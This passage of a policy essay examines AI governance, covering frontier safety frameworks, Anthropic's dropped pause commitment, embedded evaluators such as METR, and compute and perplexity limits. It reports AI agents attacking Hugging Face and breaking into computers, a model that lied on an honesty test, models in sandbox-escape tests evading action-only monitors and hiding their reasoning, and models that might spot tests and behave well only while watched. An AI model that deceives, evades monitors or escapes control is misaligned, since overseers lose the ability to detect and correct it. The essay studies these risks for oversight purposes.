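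| Asilomar principle 22 | AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly | "Strict" safety and control measures | Nobody | None |
| OECD on safety | AI that risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour | Be able to override, repair or retire it | Nobody in particular | None |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on off-switches | "Powerful" AI | Let operators shut it down promptly | Independent overseers, not yet named | Liability, and prosecution of executives after a catastrophe |

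Supplying the missing parts takes a series of decisions that the principle does not settle. As Mittelstadt points out, agreement on a principle doesn't justify the detailed requirements people derive from it, so each step needs its own defence. Someone who signed "humans should stay in control" might reasonably reject every line of the following rule, which is invented for illustration:

*A developer running more than 100 AI agents that can execute code must have operators on duty who can spot harmful actions and halt every agent within five minutes. Outside inspectors will secretly plant harmful actions, and the operators must catch at least 90% of them. If they don't, the agents stay off until the operators pass.*

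### What each step leaves out

Before choosing a trigger, whoever writes the rule has to decide what control means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when necessary, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results. Having a human approve each decision can require a very large staff, though it sounds safest. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, each asked permission once a minute, and each request took 30 seconds to check, the developer would need 600 people checking at all times. If it hired fewer, they would probably end up approving requests without checking them.

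The example therefore puts humans on the loop, so they no longer approve individual actions. It also assumes that the developer should be using agents, which leaves out half of Principle 16, since that principle covered *whether* to delegate as well as how.

The main advantage of the 100-agent trigger is that an inspector can check it by counting. It applies during testing as well as after release, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But fewer than 100 agents can also do damage, and a chatbot that can't run code can do damage by giving a government minister bad advice. A trigger based on the agents' capabilities would match the danger more closely, if developers and regulators could agree on how to measure them.

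The required action turns the declaration's "promptly" into five minutes, though any such number is partly arbitrary. If each of 1,200 agents acts once every ten seconds, they will take 36,000 actions before the deadline, some of which may be impossible to undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that consulting a person only after an irreversible action is notification rather than control. The rule could require advance approval only for irreversible actions, but someone would then have to decide which actions count. Deleting the only copy of a file clearly does, but it's less clear whether sending an email does.

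An off-switch alone isn't enough, though it would be easier to test. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A switch provides only the first. The attack on Hugging Face went on for six days, and a switch is no use during an attack nobody has noticed, so the rule also requires operators to spot harmful actions. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people can understand and override high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed many of these duties until December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

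A rule can most easily become a formality when compliance is measured, for example if an inspector only confirms that an operator was present and had a button to press. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how well people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers. People often trust a machine too much even when they are trying to check it, a tendency called automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made when using AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments on scans.

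Planting enough actions tests the operators' real performance. If inspectors plant 20, operators who usually catch only 80% will still reach the 90% pass mark about one time in five. If inspectors plant 100, the same operators will pass less than 1% of the time. Setting the pass mark at 90% is a judgement about acceptable risk, which more testing can't settle. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that there is no "ground truth" for what is safe enough.

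The test also covers only the kinds of failure inspectors have imagined. A capable AI system might hide a harmful action better than an inspector would, or recognise the test and behave well until it ends. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats evaluating oversight as an unsolved research problem and warns that human oversight cannot address every risk.

A company that gains more from speed than it expects to lose in fines will pay the fines, so the penalty is to switch off its agents, which takes away the speed. This would be serious for a company that relies on them to write its code, but a regulator might hesitate to impose it if hospitals relied on the same agents. Allowing exceptions would bring back the discretion that the rule was meant to remove. The penalty follows a failed test rather than a disaster, because a large enough disaster could leave nobody able to impose it. But the penalty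 has to be lighter for honest failures than for hidden ones, or companies will have a reason to conceal their mistakes.

An outsider can tell whether a developer has kept this rule, so it is far more useful than the principle in holding rivals to an agreement. But it covers much less. A company could pass every inspection while handing one important decision after another to AI, until its managers no longer understood the business well enough to overrule the AI.

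### What vague principles are still good for

People can appeal to a principle to expose that gap when a company obeys the rule but control is still slipping away. Vague wording also lets people start work even if they disagree about the details. Mittelstadt accepts that statements of principle can focus public debate on a common set of problems. UNESCO meant its recommendation to guide later laws, and Clark similarly hoped in 2018 that agreed norms would give legislators templates.

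There is some evidence that principles get turned into rules. According to OECD (2024), few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by early 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had adopted the OECD principles had one. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the principles in theirs. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention took their definition of an AI system from the OECD. A shared definition helps because every trigger depends on how AI is defined, and companies would find it harder to comply with laws that each defined it differently.

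However, the OECD was assessing its own work, and many countries would probably have written AI strategies anyway once the technology became important. It is also easier for a country to borrow a definition than to accept a duty. The same report found that countries still rarely monitored or evaluated how they carried out their strategies.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses a five-step scale to measure how far a country's policy has moved beyond vague wording on meaningful human control. A policy that doesn't define the idea gets the lowest mark, and one that mentions it without defining it clearly gets the next. The top mark requires a comprehensive framework with provisions for people to override the system and intervene. A country could raise its score by redrafting its policy, without anyone checking whether an operator can stop a real system in time.

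## Company promises and outside evaluators

The leading AI companies have written safety rules for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks, that are much closer to enforceable than the OECD's or UNESCO's principles. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish and follow such frameworks.

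### How a safety framework works

A company first sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company then tests each new model for signs of that ability, for example by giving it laboratory planning tasks or by comparing novices who use it with novices who don't. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have specified safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security to prevent theft of the model. Under the strictest frameworks, a company without these safeguards must pause until it has them.

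A company has to test its models often enough to get a warning before one becomes dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. It set the warning level low enough that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Suppose a model reaches the warning level at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. If it passes a test at 0.9 units, its next test comes at 3.6, which is past the warning level but below the dangerous one. If the company tested only after every tenfold increase, the next test would come at 9, which is too late. The method works only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly and the company has guessed correctly where the danger begins.

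A framework like this has all four parts of an enforceable rule: a trigger (the threshold), a required action (the safeguards), a measurement (the tests) and a consequence (the pause). But the company writes the rule, judges its own test results and decides whether to pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with each higher level requiring stricter safeguards. The company said it would have to pause training more powerful models if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

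This promise always had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. In 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a similar clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective.

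The reasoning behind these clauses is that once a dangerous system is available, a second one adds less risk. That is fair for some kinds of misuse, since a criminal needs only one model, but less convincing for loss of control, because every poorly guarded system is another that might escape. The clauses also let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else, even if each of the others stays slightly more careful.

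In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stronger filters and security that its policy required. The policy led the company to spend money on safeguards it might otherwise have put off. That same month, however, just as the security standard took effect, the company narrowed it to exclude some employees who might steal a model.

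In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause:

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or hold back the model | Delay only if Anthropic thinks it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| A rival is less careful | May lower safeguards in exceptional cases | Aim to match or exceed rivals' safety efforts |
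| What the policy covers | Anthropic's own commitments | Anthropic's own commitments, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| What the public learns | Results of tests against thresholds | Regular Risk Reports that make an overall case about danger, with outside review of some |

Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that it could not meet some of the highest security standards without government help. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this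 pressure.

Kaplan's argument is the one a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would make, and it may be correct. Karnofsky makes the more interesting argument that a strict rule can lead a company to test less honestly. If a test result could cost a company billions of dollars, the people running the test will want a particular answer. But Anthropic could have relieved that pressure by keeping the pause and letting somebody else run the tests.

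The new condition for a delay is weak in a close race. If three companies are within a few months of one another, none has much of a lead, so none would have to delay, even though companies are most likely to cut corners when the race is close. They can still slow down voluntarily. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after this year's incidents.

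### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model parameters from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

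A zero means that outsiders could find no evidence of the promised protection. The company may still have good security, because companies have good reason to keep the details secret. But when a principle is supposed to reassure rivals, a lack of evidence is nearly as bad as poor security.

By late 2025, 12 companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare these frameworks with risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would still have scored only about 50%. The scores measure the quality of the promises, not whether companies keep them.

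The best evidence of breaches comes from watchdogs. Gallagher writes for one, the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on it, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

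Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. Deep Think scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later that it had run additional ones. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model.

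OpenAI's case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

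The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and each of these companies offered a defence. But each defence relied on the company's own interpretation of its promise. xAI decided which models its limit covered, Google decided what counted as a new model, and OpenAI decided what its own sentence meant. The companies may have been right in one or two cases, but the public would have had better reason to believe them if an independent body had been able to settle these questions before release.

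An auditor can't help much if the rules are weak. Shortly before a California law requiring safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a second, thinner framework to comply with it. Gallagher points out that only this framework, which made few promises, was legally binding, while the company's more detailed promises were not. An auditor who checked the binding framework would probably find that Anthropic had obeyed it. In the United States, financial auditors check companies against accounting rules written by an independent board of experts, which a federal regulator supervises, but AI has no equivalent yet.

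### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

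1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

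Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, because the people who build a product are poor judges of its faults and someone who doesn't report to them should check it. Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord gives outside auditors and company boards a much clearer role. But it has no capability thresholds, limits on speed or penalties, does not define what it means for a control to work, and creates no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

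The accord's signatories and their critics disagree about what it means. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks said that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump himself praised "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reports. These readings are all compatible with the text, but they differ on whether anything should follow. The accord's vague reference to future laws is its most important part if the accord is a first step, but is unnecessary if companies can police themselves.

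Basu notes that on that same Tuesday, while OpenAI was presenting new products, the *New York Times* reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents first broke into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, it weakens the case for self-policing, because OpenAI already had people doing some of the internal checking team's work but no one who could make executives listen. A board committee might be able to do that, though its members also have a duty to consider what a delay would cost the company.

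### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model for a few weeks, through the same kind of connection a customer uses. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access to an AI company, similar to an employee's. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. He wanted evaluators to report incidents, examine both the models and how companies train them, and check that companies keep their safety commitments. By November he was proposing the arrangement as one part of federal law.

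In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

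Being present during training matters because a company makes many safety decisions long before a model is finished. An evaluator who sees only the final model can't tell whether the company tried ten training methods and kept the one with the best test score, but one inside the company can ask the person who ran the training.

Under its terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified, without revealing the removed information.

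Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It has hired the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation, and in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But Accenture and Anthropic had launched a joint business group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt Accenture's sales, so it is hard to see how the firm satisfies Anthropic's criteria. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

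METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges concludes that it isn't one. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive, and has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed by a grant-maker whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time.

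This last objection is the most serious, because it undermines Amodei's use of bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In the United States, examiners from federal regulators work inside the largest banks. A bank can't dismiss these examiners, they can demand records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish an unfavourable report, which may embarrass Anthropic, but it has no power to make the company do anything.

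Even real bank supervisors miss a lot. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports. Supervisors had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that it had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. These cases suggest that six evaluators without legal powers will probably overlook important things, and that Anthropic may be slow to fix what they do find. Embedding evaluators may still help, since nobody knows how many losses the bank examiners prevented.

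### What METR found

METR had assessed several AI companies before one of them gave it a desk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. The pilot showed that competing companies would give the same evaluator access.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests, that the model could not yet do such research. Without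 an outside reviewer, readers would have seen a correct conclusion and had no reason to doubt the argument for it.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in one of the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure counts in favour of the new policy, because companies rarely volunteer such mistakes.

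In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the new rating on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained them well or guarded them securely. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

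Anthropic can't rely on weak models to keep the risk low indefinitely, because it is trying to make them more capable. Good safeguards could keep the risk low as the models improve, but they have to be in place before the models become capable enough to pose a serious risk. METR doubted that the company's methods would show when its models had reached that point.

METR's October review was lightweight. METR wrote it from the internal version of the risk report, without employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

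METR published the first results of its deeper access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is serious because thresholds trigger everything else in a safety framework. A threshold is not yet clear enough to enforce if a company and an evaluator can examine the same models and disagree about whether they have crossed it.

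The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains how much METR could disclose about Anthropic's progress in using AI to speed up its own research. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, whereas three weeks earlier it had described much narrower categories. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster.

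That concern is legitimate, because a detailed public account of how to accelerate AI research with AI would help less careful developers. But withholding the details leaves readers trusting METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Another evaluator with the same access could also check METR's interpretation without publishing secrets, although Anthropic would still choose both evaluators.

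Cotra thinks that talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, evaluators should behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about how a company might lose control of its models and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. People could also judge the evaluators, since a friendly evaluator who merely announced that the risk was low would have no evidence to support it. The November assessment fell well short of this ideal, which readers know only because METR insisted on the right to disclose the redactions.

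### Obstacles inside the companies

Embedded evaluators depend on two sources of information, the models and the staff, and both became less reliable during the autumn.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers use a second AI system, called a monitor, to read this reasoning and flag problems, such as an agent planning to cheat on a test. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

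The models in these tests were following instructions, so the results show what models can do, not what they do without being told to. Even so, an evaluator with access to every record in a company won't find a model's plans if the model never writes them down. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A company could train its models to keep their reasoning readable, but it would have an incentive not to if this made them slower or less capable, so an embedded evaluator should check whether the company is doing it.

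The other source is people. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

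The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since OpenAI has not published its investigation. Companies have real secrets, and an employee who shares them carelessly can deserve dismissal even if the recipient is a respected evaluator. But whichever account is right, other employees who aren't sure what they can share may share less, and evaluators will then hear mainly what managers want them to hear. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and its researchers. Embedded evaluation would also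 be safer for staff if a company could not punish them for anything those rules allowed.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in admitting evaluators, but it has attracted some of the harshest criticism. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the company's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. Within a week, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

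Some signatories were safety researchers, and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The fact that they all signed is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust the company than of how dangerous its models are.

Amodei had answered many of the same charges in October, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's objections included the weakened policy, the second framework, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei regards the spending as ordinary business that came before his call for pacing, and defends the policy changes by saying the company needed flexibility. He admits that Anthropic could have handled some other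 matters better, such as a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals.

His main defence is that Anthropic has made expensive choices for safety. It supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, added strict filters against biological weapons, delayed a model called Mythos and refused to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that these choices were very expensive. In November Amodei wrote that the company's record supports its "race to the top" strategy, which he thinks works best when the company is at the frontier.

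These sacrifices are good evidence that the company cares about more than profit. But most of them concern misuse, politics or who gets to buy the models, and only the delay to Mythos bears directly on the complaint that Anthropic is racing. Nobody can observe what the rest of the industry would have done without Anthropic, either. If its rivals would have moved almost as fast anyway, staying at the frontier does little harm and may improve safety a great deal. But if they are racing partly because Anthropic is close behind or ahead of them, the strategy adds to the danger it is meant to reduce. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but its own leaders would decide when the evidence was strong enough.

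## Limits on the speed and capability of AI development

In 2026, Amodei and several competitors proposed limits under which companies would keep building more capable models, but more slowly, or only up to an agreed level until safety work caught up. These limits would take effect much sooner than Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic concludes that nobody can build AI safely, which would apply only at the last possible moment, if ever.

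### The proposals of 2026

The employees' statement of July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls for US support for an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and nobody yet knows how to slow everyone at once. It does not ask anyone to slow down. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed but warned that a badly run version could make things worse.

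In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, so outsiders could check any promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Companies could take the steps out of order and would keep training models throughout.

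*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, argues that AI companies should measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Under its proposal, companies would agree on a series of common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), they would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models well enough and had better tools to watch them, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning.

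Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman justify limits partly by arguing that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

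OpenAI's proposal supplies only some of what an enforceable rule needs. It suggests a measurement and a required action, and bases the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, though rivals would probably be less willing to accept a number that a company published before consulting them.

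### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

All four proposals respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, so it matters how far it has progressed. OpenAI said in September that AI systems were not yet driving successive generations of AI by themselves. However, its agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and AI was speeding up parts of the research behind the next models (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). By November, AI was also contributing ideas for pretraining methods at OpenAI (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*). Pachocki thinks a flood of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

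Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress. In October it said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of capabilities was rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

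Both statements could be true. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so AI's help might have been just enough to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, although Google chose and made them itself.

Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other end, each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it. The leading companies appear to be in between, and they publish too little for outsiders to tell how quickly they are moving along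 the spectrum.

### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the easiest thing to limit, and a common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic called that figure a starting point for regulation when it supported California's AI safety law. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

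Better training methods erode a fixed threshold quickly. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability about fourfold each year. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take:

- 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year
- 10²⁵ FLOP after 20 months
- about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years

Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore give regulators only 20 months before models as capable as today's could again be trained with too little compute to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated slower progress, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, regulators would have 27 months. But the estimate measures only how well models predict text, so it leaves out the gains from later training, and it ends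 before AI could do much research. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if companies don't train with much more compute.

A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each cut would bring in smaller developers and smaller clusters of chips, which are harder to find. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes later training as well as pretraining, and worries that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply adds that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most". The disclosure weakens the case for thresholds on single training runs more than the case for limits on a company's total compute, because even an efficient company runs many experiments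 before it finds a method that works.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to model the race, prefers a limit of that second kind. It would cap the compute that companies use for AI research and let them use the rest to serve customers. Companies would have less reason to disguise one big training run as several small ones, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from customer use on the same chips.

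### Limits on perplexity

Perplexity measures what pretraining achieved instead of how much calculation went into it. To find it, engineers show a model text that it has not seen before, one fragment at a time, and record the probability p that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. For a text of T fragments, the log-perplexity, also called loss, is:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

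Perplexity is e to the power of L. Suppose a text has two fragments, and the model gave the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%. Then L is (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.2, and the perplexity is about 3.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 3.3 equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity.

In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models for the first time. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the abilities come from 杨's summary of the same essay. The third column converts each score into the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct fragment, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over fragments.

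| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The improvement from 37% to 47% looks small compared with the change in what the models can do. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how predictable text is in principle. As models get close to predicting text as well as is possible, a tiny fall in perplexity could bring a huge gain in ability, so negotiators would struggle to decide how far apart successive limits should be.

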